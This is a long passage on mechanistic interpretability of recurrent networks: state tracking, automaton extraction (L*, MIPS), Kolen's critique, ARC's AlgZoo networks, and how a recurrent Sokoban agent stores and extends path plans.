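Grazzi and colleagues proved that Mamba with negative factors can't count modulo 6 at every length, but it still reached length 200. A network can therefore do well beyond its training length without having an algorithm that works in general. Gated DeltaProduct can represent an exact solution for three objects, but it still failed beyond length 400. *M²RNN* (2026) reports a similar pattern after training on sequences of length 128. Gated DeltaProduct was nearly perfect up to length 256 but not beyond, while a GRU was at least 99.5 per cent accurate up to length 512.

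Chung and colleagues also added noise at step 20 to the state of the networks trained on three objects, and compared each run with an undisturbed run on the same inputs. The non-linear networks removed most of the error. In the linear networks, either the error grew or all differences between states faded, including those the task depends on. They also compared the scatter of hidden states for the same order of objects with the distance between the average states for different orders. The point where the scatter reached half that distance predicted the length at which the linear networks failed.

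Some tasks also require the network to rescale its state as it runs, which a linear recurrence can't do. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), DeltaNet with the wider range was trained on records of running Python programs and learned to track their state reliably. But if a program's steps are partly random, the network has to keep a probability for each possible state and rescale these probabilities after new evidence. Without rescaling, the stored numbers can shrink exponentially until they are lost.

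These measurements support the explanation of why linear networks fail, but they don't show which algorithm the successful ones use. A perfect score on parity, for example, doesn't show that a trained Mamba multiplies a unit by −1 at every 1 in the input. This should be easy to check in a one-layer network, because the factors don't depend on the old state. A researcher could read off the factor at each input, then change it from −1 to 1 at a single 1 and see whether all later answers flip.

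## Can a state machine or a program be read off a trained network?

Extraction methods use a trained network's hidden states or its answers to build a finite-state machine or a computer program. Researchers don't have to propose an algorithm first, as they do when they test whether a trained Mamba computes parity by flipping a sign.

### Dividing the hidden states into cells

Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) extracted finite-state machines from small recurrent networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes their work in the history of mechanistic interpretability. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes the 1996 procedure. With a final merging step, the procedure runs as follows.

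1. Divide the range of each unit into equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into cells.
2. Start in the cell that contains the network's starting state, give the network each possible input, and record which cell it moves to.
3. Repeat this from every new cell, letting the first hidden state that landed there represent the whole cell, until no new cells appear.
4. Merge cells that give the same output now and after every possible continuation.

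The two-unit parity network shows how this works. If each unit's range is cut at 0.5, the procedure finds three cells.

| Cell | Output | Next cell after a 0 | Next cell after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | even | (0,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | odd | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | even | (0,0) | (1,0) |

The rows for (0,0) and (1,1) are identical apart from their labels, so merging these cells leaves the two-state parity machine. Cutting and merging together define a state map, and neither step used the fact that the task was parity.

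A state map is correct only if all the hidden states in each cell lead to matching results, but the procedure checks only one state per cell. That is enough for the parity network, where each cell contains a single reachable state. In a network with graded activations, a cell may contain states that lead to different results, and the procedure would not detect this.

Smaller cells reduce this risk but soon become too numerous. Omlin and Giles used networks with eight units, for which two intervals per unit make 256 cells. With fifty units, the same division makes about $10^{15}$. When Weiss and colleagues tried the procedure on larger GRUs, it did not complete a machine within 1,000 seconds. The unfinished machines often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no sequences of length 1,000.

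On the sequences they did cover, these machines often agreed with the network more than 99 per cent of the time. But there were so many cells that each hidden state may have been alone in its cell, in which case the machine merely lists what the network did. Other researchers group similar hidden states with a clustering algorithm, which produces far fewer cells. They still have to choose the number of clusters in advance, and the method can't detect when a cluster is too coarse.

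### Asking the network questions

Weiss and colleagues instead used L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an unknown finite-state machine from a teacher that can answer whether the machine accepts a given string and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the proposed machine misclassifies.

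L\* keeps a list of prefixes and a list of continuations and queries every combination. If the same continuation gets different answers after two prefixes, those prefixes must lead to different states, by the reasoning behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem. L\* assigns prefixes to the same state if their answers have matched for every continuation so far. A counterexample provides a new continuation that separates prefixes L\* had wrongly grouped.

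A trained network can serve as the teacher for single strings by classifying them. Checking a whole machine against the network is harder, because no finite list of strings can prove that the two agree on every input. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher machine by grouping the network's hidden states into cells, starting with one cell that contains them all. Their program runs the same inputs through the network, the rougher machine and the L\* machine, and looks for conflicts.

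If the network and the L\* machine classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. The program also looks for a cell that corresponds to two different states of the L\* machine. The L\* machine has no redundant states, so it must accept some continuation from one of these states and reject it from the other. The program appends this continuation to the strings that led to the cell and runs the network on the results. If the L\* machine classifies one differently from the network, that string is a counterexample. If not, the cell contains hidden states from which the same continuation leads to different classifications, and the program splits the cell.

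Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, and the cells become finer only where the network's behaviour requires it. The search can still end too soon, because the two machines may match each other without matching the network. In one experiment with an LSTM, the search ended with a two-state machine that fitted the network poorly.

Most results were much better. Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs on seven standard test languages, whose machines have at most five states, and recovered the right machine each time in under two seconds. They then trained nine GRUs on random ten-state machines and stopped each extraction after 30 seconds. Eight of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. On random sequences of length 1,000, the extracted machines agreed with the networks about 99.9 per cent of the time. This suggests that small errors in the hidden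 states did not build up, since that would have made the networks disagree with the machines on long sequences.

Across all 54 experiments with random machines, which included LSTMs, 36 ended with exactly the language that the network had learned from.

### Networks that no small machine fits

Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise strings of letters and balanced brackets. Both networks classified all of the roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. No finite-state machine can do this task for every depth of nesting. L\* produced a series of machines that were each correct up to some depth, and each counterexample extended this by one level, up to a depth of eight. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the machines reached a depth of only two for the GRU and three for the LSTM.

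A network that counted open brackets would produce this kind of series. The counting rule is shorter than any of the larger machines and covers every depth, but L\* can't express it, so a researcher has to recognise the pattern in the series and propose the counter.

The counter would not have matched the GRU exactly either, because near the end of the extraction the program found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but within a few seconds the search found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". After about three minutes, L\* proposed a machine with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what this network had learned.

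Extraction by questions is thus a good way to find mistakes that ordinary testing misses. It reveals less about how a network stores information, because L\* uses only the network's answers. For example, L\* would find the same two-state machine in the two-unit parity network and in the recording unit with an output layer that computes the parity, although only the first updates a parity. The cells give some information about storage, but Weiss and colleagues report that the machines built from them are often less accurate than those from L\*.

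### Does the machine belong to the network or the observer?

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected to the early extraction methods. They clustered hidden states by distance, but a machine's states are defined by their future outputs, and two hidden states can be very close yet lead to different outputs.

One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number at every step and drops the whole-number part. An observer writes A if the number is below one third, C if it is above two thirds, and B otherwise. The first eight letters are A, A, B, C, B, A, B, C whether the system starts from 0.100 or 0.101. The ninth letter is B in the first case (0.600) and C in the second (0.856). Halving the gap between the starting numbers would delay this split by only about one step. A state machine extracted by dividing the numbers into cells like these will seem to jump at random between them, however small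 the cells are, although the system follows a fixed rule.

Recurrent networks can behave in the same way. Kolen ran a three-unit network from 1,000 starting states within a radius of 0.01. The runs began to give different outputs at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth their states had spread over the whole region the network's activity covers.

Kolen also argues that the kind of machine extracted depends on the cells the observer chooses. For example, an observer might check a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing "r" when it is on the right and "l" when it is on the left. Each turn produces a run of r's and then a run of l's of nearly the same length. The collection of such runs for wheels of every speed has the structure of $a^n b^n$, which no finite-state machine can recognise. If the observer adds a middle region, the same wheels produce the structure of $a^n b^n c^n$,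 which belongs to a still more complex class of languages.

This example proves less than it seems to. A single wheel turning at a fixed speed gives runs of only a few different lengths, so the unlimited matching comes from pooling many wheels. The wheel also has no inputs, and the observer is free to choose its outputs. A network trained to recognise strings has both inputs and outputs, so the smallest machine that gives the same answers is unique, up to the names of its states. The observer still chooses how to group the hidden states, and sensitivity to small differences causes trouble for that grouping.

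### What noise requires

Networks that must work despite noise can't rely on such small differences. Suppose noise can move the value of one unit by up to 0.1 in either direction. Two values that the network must treat differently have to be more than 0.2 apart, or noise could turn both into the same value. At most ten such values fit between −1 and 1. The same reasoning applies to any number of units with a limited range, since only finitely many regions of a given size fit into a limited space.

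Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, developed this idea into a theory of what extraction methods find. If a network carries out a finite-state machine robustly, its hidden states must fall into separate regions that correspond to the machine's states. Because these regions are a property of the network, an observer can be wrong about their boundaries.

Casey also concluded that noisy recurrent networks can carry out only finite-state computations, but acknowledged in *Correction to Proof* that the original proof was technically incorrect. In *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, Maass and Orponen reached a similar result for a broad class of models, in which even arbitrarily small noise reduces their computational power to that of a finite-state machine. My argument about ten values doesn't extend to an LSTM's cell, whose value can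 keep growing as it counts.

These results answer Kolen's objection only for robust networks. His three-unit network isn't robust, and the theory doesn't predict whether training will produce a network that is. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that with long enough training, networks can become true finite-state machines because of their attractors. To ensure discrete states, Das and Mozer built clustering into the training, treating each hidden state as one of a few discrete states that inaccurate weights had blurred.

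Kolen does not object to extracting a state machine if the researcher only wants the machine and will discard the network. A researcher who wants to explain the network should first check that it is robust by adding noise to its hidden states and seeing whether they return to the region they came from.

### From hidden states to a Python program

A finite-state machine that adds two binary numbers is a table of states and transitions, and a reader would still have to work out from the table that it does addition. Michaud and colleagues built MIPS, a system that tries to turn such tables into short Python programs. It runs in four stages without human help.

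MIPS first trains the smallest network it can find with perfect test accuracy. Within this network, small feed-forward networks compute the new hidden state and the output. MIPS tries increasing sizes, with five random starts for each, and then searches back for a smaller size that also works. For 16 of the 62 benchmark tasks, a hidden state of one number was enough.

MIPS then simplifies the weights. It changes coordinates as described earlier, removes constants that have no lasting effect, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this simplification, the program extracted from a network that adds its last five inputs is full of constants such as 190 and 480. The simplified program stores the last five inputs in five variables and adds them.

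In the third stage, MIPS looks for bits or whole numbers in the hidden states. If the states form $2^b$ clusters, it treats them as combinations of $b$ bits. Otherwise it looks for a lattice, a regular grid on which each point stands for a set of whole numbers. In one dimension, it finds the largest step that divides all the gaps between points. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite these points as $1.5k + 0.2$, where $k$ is 1, 2, 4 and 5.

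Finally, MIPS lists how the bits or whole numbers change with each input and searches for formulas that reproduce the list. For bits, it compares a few logical formulas and keeps the shortest. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula and then all formulas of up to six symbols.

### Four clusters that add binary numbers

In the addition task, the network reads one bit from each number at a time, starting with the units column. Its hidden states form the four clusters mentioned earlier, one for each combination of the output bit $a$ and the carry $b$. If the inputs are $c$ and $d$, the program's rules are

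$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Adding 3 and 3 takes the program through all four combinations.

| Column | Input bits $c$, $d$ | Old carry | New output bit $a$ | New carry $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0 | 0 |
| Ones | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
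| Fours | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from the ones column, the output bits are 0, 1, 1, so the result is 110 in binary, or 6. This is the carrying method children learn, but in base two.

The old value of $a$ doesn't appear in either rule, so the algorithm only needs to store the carry. The network has four clusters instead of two because its output layer receives only the hidden state, so the hidden state must also contain the digit about to be output. An account of the network's memory has to include this digit, although an account of the algorithm could leave it out.

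The clusters have no labels, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning four pairs of bits to them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For example, one bit could record whether the output and the carry differ, and the program would be just as accurate, but it would have to combine two bits to report each digit. Choosing between equally accurate state maps by program length is reasonable, but the network doesn't determine that rule.

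Michaud and colleagues also translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language for proving that programs are correct, and proved that it adds all pairs of ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, and the evidence that the network agrees with the program comes from tests. There are only about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so it would be easy to run the network on every one.

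### Where MIPS succeeds and fails

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. In January 2024, Michaud and colleagues compared it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 30 when given examples and three attempts. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed, including addition and the parity of all bits so far. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so the result measures only how often extraction works on networks that have already learned their task.

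A correct program doesn't always make a task easier to understand. For the task of reporting whether both current input bits are 1, the program could be "c and d". MIPS produced one that remembers two bits and updates one of them with a formula of six clauses. This program is correct and may well describe the clusters in that network, but it makes the task look more complicated than it is.

The failures had two main causes. Some networks were close to finite-state machines, but noise and non-linear effects led MIPS to assign the wrong whole numbers to a few states. MIPS then found no formula that fitted every entry in its list, although a person might have seen the pattern and ignored the exceptions. This happened on the task of subtracting the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one.

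Other networks, such as those that output the most common number so far, used continuous variables. MIPS cannot describe these networks because it assumes that every network is a finite-state machine. It also failed on balanced brackets, on addition in bases three to seven, and on finding the largest number so far, even though a network with a single hidden number can find the largest number.

### Random jumps without separate attractors

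MIPS and the clustering methods depend on hidden states forming separate clusters, one or more for each state of the machine. Torre and colleagues trained networks to imitate machines with a few discrete states and found that the hidden states were arranged differently.

The study used hidden Markov models, which jump at random between states and emit a symbol at each step. The probabilities of the jumps and symbols depend only on the current state. The simplest model has two states and stays in its current state at each step with probability 0.95. One state emits the symbol 1 in 99 per cent of steps, and the other emits the symbol 3 equally often. The networks were simple recurrent networks, mostly with 150 units, and their only input was random noise. Training adjusted them until their output sequences had nearly the same statistics as the model's.

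As mentioned earlier, these networks have only a single fixed point without noise and circle between slow regions when noise is added. They do not have one attractor for each state, with noise occasionally pushing the activity from one to another, although that would be an obvious way to build such a network. The size of the orbit grew with the variance of the noise, and in each slow region the network favoured one symbol.

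The number of slow regions did not always match the number of states. When Torre and colleagues trained networks on models with up to five states in a row, the networks represented the intermediate states by changing how the output layer read the position on the orbit, rather than by adding slow regions. A clustering method that counted slow regions would therefore have found too few states.

### What triggers a jump

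In the network that imitated the two-state model, six units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, control the jumps. Three trigger the jump in one direction and three the jump back. While the activity is in a slow region, the three that trigger the jump out of it receive strongly negative input, so they are off. At the edge of the region their input is close to zero, and a small amount of noise can switch them on. They then excite each other and send the activity to the other region along a nearly fixed path.

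Two larger groups, containing about 70 units, add up the noise over many steps. Each group excites itself and one set of kick neurons, and inhibits the others.

Torre and colleagues tested this account by changing the activity of these units while keeping the starting state and the noise the same. The network's activity stayed in its slow region when they silenced the kick neurons, and also when they left those neurons intact but removed the noise reaching them through the larger groups. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or that noise made the network's activity overshoot the region on the other side. When they made the same changes to units outside these groups, the network kept switching normally.

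These tests are good evidence for the mechanism, because the controls rule out general damage and the two ways of blocking a jump give consistent results. They also support part of the state-machine description, because silencing three units removes one transition, like deleting one arrow from a diagram of the machine.

They don't show that the network carries out the hidden Markov model. For a machine with random jumps, the condition on the state map becomes

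$$P(m(h_{t+1}) = s' \mid h_t) = T(m(h_t), s')$$

for every reachable hidden state $h_t$ and every state $s'$, where $T(s, s')$ is the model's probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. All hidden states in one slow region would need to have the same chance of leaving it at the next step. In this network, a state near the edge is much more likely to leave than one in the middle.

The difference should be visible in how long the network stays in each region. In the two-state model, stays average 20 steps, but one in 20 lasts a single step. A network that has to accumulate noise before it can jump should have fewer very short stays. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as nearly periodic, which is consistent with this. Comparing the lengths of stays directly would show how much the network differs from the two-state model.

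"Two-state machine" is therefore a fair description of this network's output and of which transitions its parts control. It does not describe the memory accurately, because the network's current state depends on continuing noise, and its position within a region affects what it does next. A more accurate algorithm would have at least one more variable, representing how close the network is to its next jump.

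### Networks too small to hide anything

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has set a stricter test of how complete such explanations are. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Among the recurrent networks, ARC has focused on those that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

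ARC considers an explanation complete only if it lets us estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs. Naming a plausible algorithm is not enough. ARC also measures, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation takes for granted. For full understanding, these should not exceed what training could have produced by selecting the weights.

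The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two units and ten parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it has to find the smaller. ARC built an exact version by hand, which shows how the trained one works. After the first number, the units hold

$$p = \max(0, x_0), \qquad q = \max(0, -x_0)$$

Whichever sign $x_0$ has, $p - q = x_0$. After the second number, they become

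$$p' = \max(0,\, x_1 - (p - q)) = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_0), \qquad q' = \max(0,\, (p - q) - x_1) = \max(0,\, x_0 - x_1)$$

The network chooses the first position if $p'$ is larger and the second if $q'$ is larger. With 3 and 1, for example, $p'$ is 0 and $q'$ is 2, so it correctly chooses the second.

In the trained network, some weights that should balance each other differ by about one part in 2,000. From this difference, ARC calculated that the network should make an error on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. The explanation relies on about 40 bits of coincidence, which ARC thinks training could plausibly account for.

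A network with four units and 32 parameters finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network. It used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases.

The next network has 16 units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC can explain five of its units. Two of them, numbered 2 and 4, together keep the largest number so far. Their updates are approximately

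$$u_2' = \max(0,\, u_2 + u_4), \qquad u_4' = \max(0,\, x - (u_2 + u_4))$$

If $u_2 + u_4$ is the largest number so far (or 0, if none has been positive), then at the next step unit 2 stores that value and unit 4 stores the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't, so their sum is again the largest number so far. For example, after the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9, unit 2 holds 1.2 and unit 4 holds 0. This network has no finite-state machine to extract, because the inputs and the stored maximum can take any value.

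The other three units use this result to compute similar quantities, two of which leave one earlier number out of the maximum. If the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest, so a full set of such maxima would be enough to do the task. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten maxima and is 99 per cent accurate.

But the hand-built network uses 22 units, so the trained one, with 16, can't follow the same design. Most of the trained network's other 11 units are densely connected to the rest, and ARC has not matched them to parts of the hand-built network. ARC also hasn't worked out how the approximations in its account of the first five units affect the answers. It therefore can't derive the network's 95.3 per cent accuracy from the weights as efficiently as it can measure it by testing the network on random lists. The partial explanation gives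 a plausible algorithm for the lists the network gets right, but doesn't explain why the network gets almost one list in 20 wrong.

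## How does a recurrent network that plays Sokoban plan its moves?

Researchers have explained a good part of a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and has about 1.29 million parameters, although ARC could not fully explain one with 432. They studied the network's behaviour first, then the contents of its state, and finally its weights. At each stage they ruled out some of the algorithms the network might be following.

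### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player must push every box on a walled grid onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights according to the rewards its moves earn, without a model of how each move changes the board. They also gave the networks no planning procedure, such as a routine for trying out moves in advance.

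Their best design, the deep repeated convolutional LSTM, stacks LSTM layers and runs the whole stack several times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and three ticks, so it performs nine layer updates before every move.

In each layer of the network, the hidden state and the cell state each have 32 channels, and each channel has one number for every square of the board. With three layers and 100 squares, this makes 19,200 numbers in all. The state of an ordinary LSTM is a list of numbers with no built-in relation to the board.

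To update a square, a layer applies kernels, which are 3 × 3 grids of weights that combine the values at that square and its eight neighbours. The kernels are the same for every square, so what the network learns about pushing a box in one place also applies elsewhere. They also limit how fast information can spread, because each update carries it only one square. (A separate connection sends each channel's average and maximum to the whole board.)

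The layout greatly improved performance. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 74 per cent for a version with ordinary LSTM layers.

### Solving more levels with extra time

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, looking for good performance on new levels, learning from little data, and better performance with more time. They tested the effect of time by making trained networks process the first board up to ten extra times before moving. The networks then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler LSTM without the spatial layout didn't improve.

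This rules out an algorithm that reacts to the board in a single pass, because processing the same board again would change nothing. But the network could be refining one stored sequence of moves, comparing several sequences, or gradually working out something other than future moves, such as which squares would trap a box.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network of this design and found that it sometimes gets extra time by pacing in a circle without touching a box. It does this even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Most of these cycles begin within the first five steps of a level.

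Several tests suggest that most pacing is not accidental. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the network made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained networks that could choose to wait. When the penalty for waiting was smaller, these networks more often waited instead of walking, but the total number of steps spent in cycles, including waits, stayed about the same.

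The extra time seems to prevent hasty pushes. The network solved some levels only when it had six waiting steps. Without those steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels.

### Future moves in the state

Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained linear probes on another network of this design to find out whether its state contains future moves. For each square, one probe predicts whether the player will step onto it later and from which side. The other predicts whether the player will push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe reads only one layer's 32 cell values for that square.

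Both probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, so their success did not come from the layout alone. Adding the values of the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the probes, which suggests that the network stores each prediction at the square it concerns.

Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths seemed to grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a path first followed a blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. Among snapshots of the network from early training, those that benefited most from extra time tended to have the plans that the probes could read best.

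The network might still choose its moves without using these predictions. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, either for the player or for a box. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the cells along the short route, and its vector for the direction that follows the long route where that route begins. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors from untrained probes.

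| Layer | Player's route, trained probe (%) | Player's route, untrained probe (%) | Box's route, trained probe (%) | Box's route, untrained probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The untrained probes often succeeded too, though their results varied widely, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can make the network take the only other one. The trained probes still did much better, especially in the third layer. The network therefore probably stores later moves when it chooses each one.

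These were simple levels made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues had tested similar probes on about 24,000 situations from difficult levels. Changing the stored direction of a box changed the push accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases. Changes that would have left a box stuck often had no effect. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. For the player's direction, the two figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. The plan therefore seems to consist mainly of box pushes, with the player's moves following from them.

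In most cases, once the researchers stopped changing the state, the network formed a better plan and followed it. The network can therefore revise a plan it has already formed.

It was still unclear whether the network compares alternative plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network stores several plans at once and could not find a value attached to each plan. They also found that the amount of waiting a level needed was unrelated to how many positions A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

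### Channels that store paths

In the next study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers examined the weights and came to a different view. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state and found that they could read the plan from individual channels without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the player will push a box right from that square.

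Twenty channels store box pushes, ten store the player's moves, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 "path channels". Most of the others mark the locations of objects, hold only the next move, or have no clear meaning.

To test the labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from the current board and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Path channels mattered more even in equal numbers, since erasing a random 37 of them caused a 41.3 per cent drop.

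Changing the box channels altered the network's next move as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier box probe. The paper presents such differences as evidence that the probes also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan. The difference for boxes is too small to show much, because the margins of error overlap. The difference for the player's moves is much larger, with 53.2 per cent for the channels and 20.7 per cent for the probe. Changing the channels that hold the next move worked in about 99 per cent of cases, but this is little evidence about planning because those channels come almost directly before the output.

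The network keeps its plan mainly by using the kernels to rebuild it from the previous hidden state, much like the pair of units described earlier that refreshed each other. This is another difference from the agreement network, where a unit keeps the subject's number in its cell while the forget gate stays open. Fixing the Sokoban network's cell state at its average at the start of every step reduced performance by only 21 per cent, and doing the same to the forget gates reduced it by less than 3 per cent. Fixing the hidden state in this way left the network unable to solve any level.

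### How a path grows

The network first places positive values in the path channels near boxes and targets. Its recurrent kernels then extend these into paths by one square per update, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target.

In this simplified example, a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 6. An arrow marks a square where the "box right" channel is active.

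| Update | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | → | |
| First | → | → | | → | → | |
| Second | → | → | → | → | → | |

The two ends of the path meet after two updates, whereas extending it from the box alone would take four. Square 6 stays empty because the box should stop there. In the real network, the kernels would extend the path too far, but negative contributions from the target and other objects cancel the excess.

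Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channels to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight paths, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it.

Once a box has a path, the network copies that path into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. The player's channels also compute a path to the box. Other channels pick out the move for the player's current square. After each move, the new positions of the player and the boxes cancel the part of the plan just carried out.

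The kernels encode part of the rules of the game, since they place activity where a push would move the box. The network therefore learned part of a model of the game, even though it was trained without one.

This account also explains why the network fails on larger boards. Its output layer fits only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that predicts the next move. The network then solved long zig-zag levels up to 15 × 15, but it failed on larger ones because the values in its path channels faded as the path grew.

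Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25 × 25 and a different level at sizes up to 40 × 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that strength.) The improvement is good evidence for the account, because the researchers used the account to choose which weights to strengthen, and strengthening all the weights did not work as well.

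### Dead ends and competing paths

The network has to remove any path that runs into a wall. It gives wall squares negative values, and the kernels that extend a path also carry these values back along it. As the blocked part weakens, another route can replace it.

To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive. In one large level, the network then tried to connect a path through a wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, in places where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, which hold moves more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9 per cent of cases in the short-term channels. The paper attributes the lower figure to negative values in the short-term channels also serving other purposes, including choosing between paths.

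When two paths would push the same box in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions inhibit each other. A small lead grows until only one direction remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within two steps. Removing the kernels that connect the two directions left both paths active.

This competition would cause trouble if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The long-term channels prevent this by storing the later push outside the competition. After the first push, the inhibition ends and the later push moves into a short-term channel.

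Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions. Most had the same pattern of inhibition between directions.

These results make it unlikely that the network's algorithm only plays moves forward from the current position. They also show that the network holds alternatives at the same time, at least for partial paths, although the 2024 study suggested otherwise.

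### Planning or search?

Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The Sokoban network meets this definition fairly well. It stores future pushes, drops paths that run into walls, and behaves differently when a researcher changes what it has stored.

The word "search" is harder to justify. The 2024 study defines it as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. The network generates competing paths and chooses between them, so whether it searches in this sense depends on whether the strength of a path counts as its value.

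The network usually takes short routes, but one experiment suggests that this is because they connect first, not because the network compares their lengths. Researchers started the network with two unfinished paths in its state, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, which arrived with stronger activity because it was straighter at the end. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter path.

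I don't think this alone disqualifies it as search. Breadth-first search, which explores all routes outwards at the same speed, also finds the shortest route by reaching the goal first. But it guarantees the shortest route, while the network's choice also depends on how straight the paths are and on unequal weights for different directions. "Search" is a reasonable name for how the network finds a route for one box, but nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level.

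In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and called the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argue that path activity resembles a value function, which estimates the future reward of each action, because targets strengthen paths and obstacles weaken them. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more cautiously call it "sort of a value function". The paper also says that the activity does not represent the penalty for each step, which was part of the training reward. The evidence that the network finds routes internally is therefore stronger than the evidence that it learned to estimate reward.

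### Other networks and open questions

Recurrence may not be necessary for this kind of planning. The slides for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* report preliminary evidence that a network without recurrence refines a Sokoban plan from layer to layer. They also report that a recurrent network plans only forwards in a simplified Pac-Man game, so planning in both directions may depend on the game as well as the network.

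*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the spatial probes to four other recurrent networks in Sokoban, with between one and eight layers. The four networks solved nearly the same share of levels. The results suggest that a shallower network plans less before each move but continues planning over later moves, soon enough to avoid losing levels. This fits the earlier evidence that the plan improves with time, but it doesn't show whether these networks use the same kernels.

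In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, the agents recovered 75.8 per cent of 11 findings. They did best at using probes and less well at explaining how plans form or changing them, and they missed the bidirectional growth. The original paper had been public since 2025, so the agents' language models may have learned some of its findings in training. The network's weights and the tests on them directly support the bidirectional growth, so the agents' failure to find it is not evidence against it.

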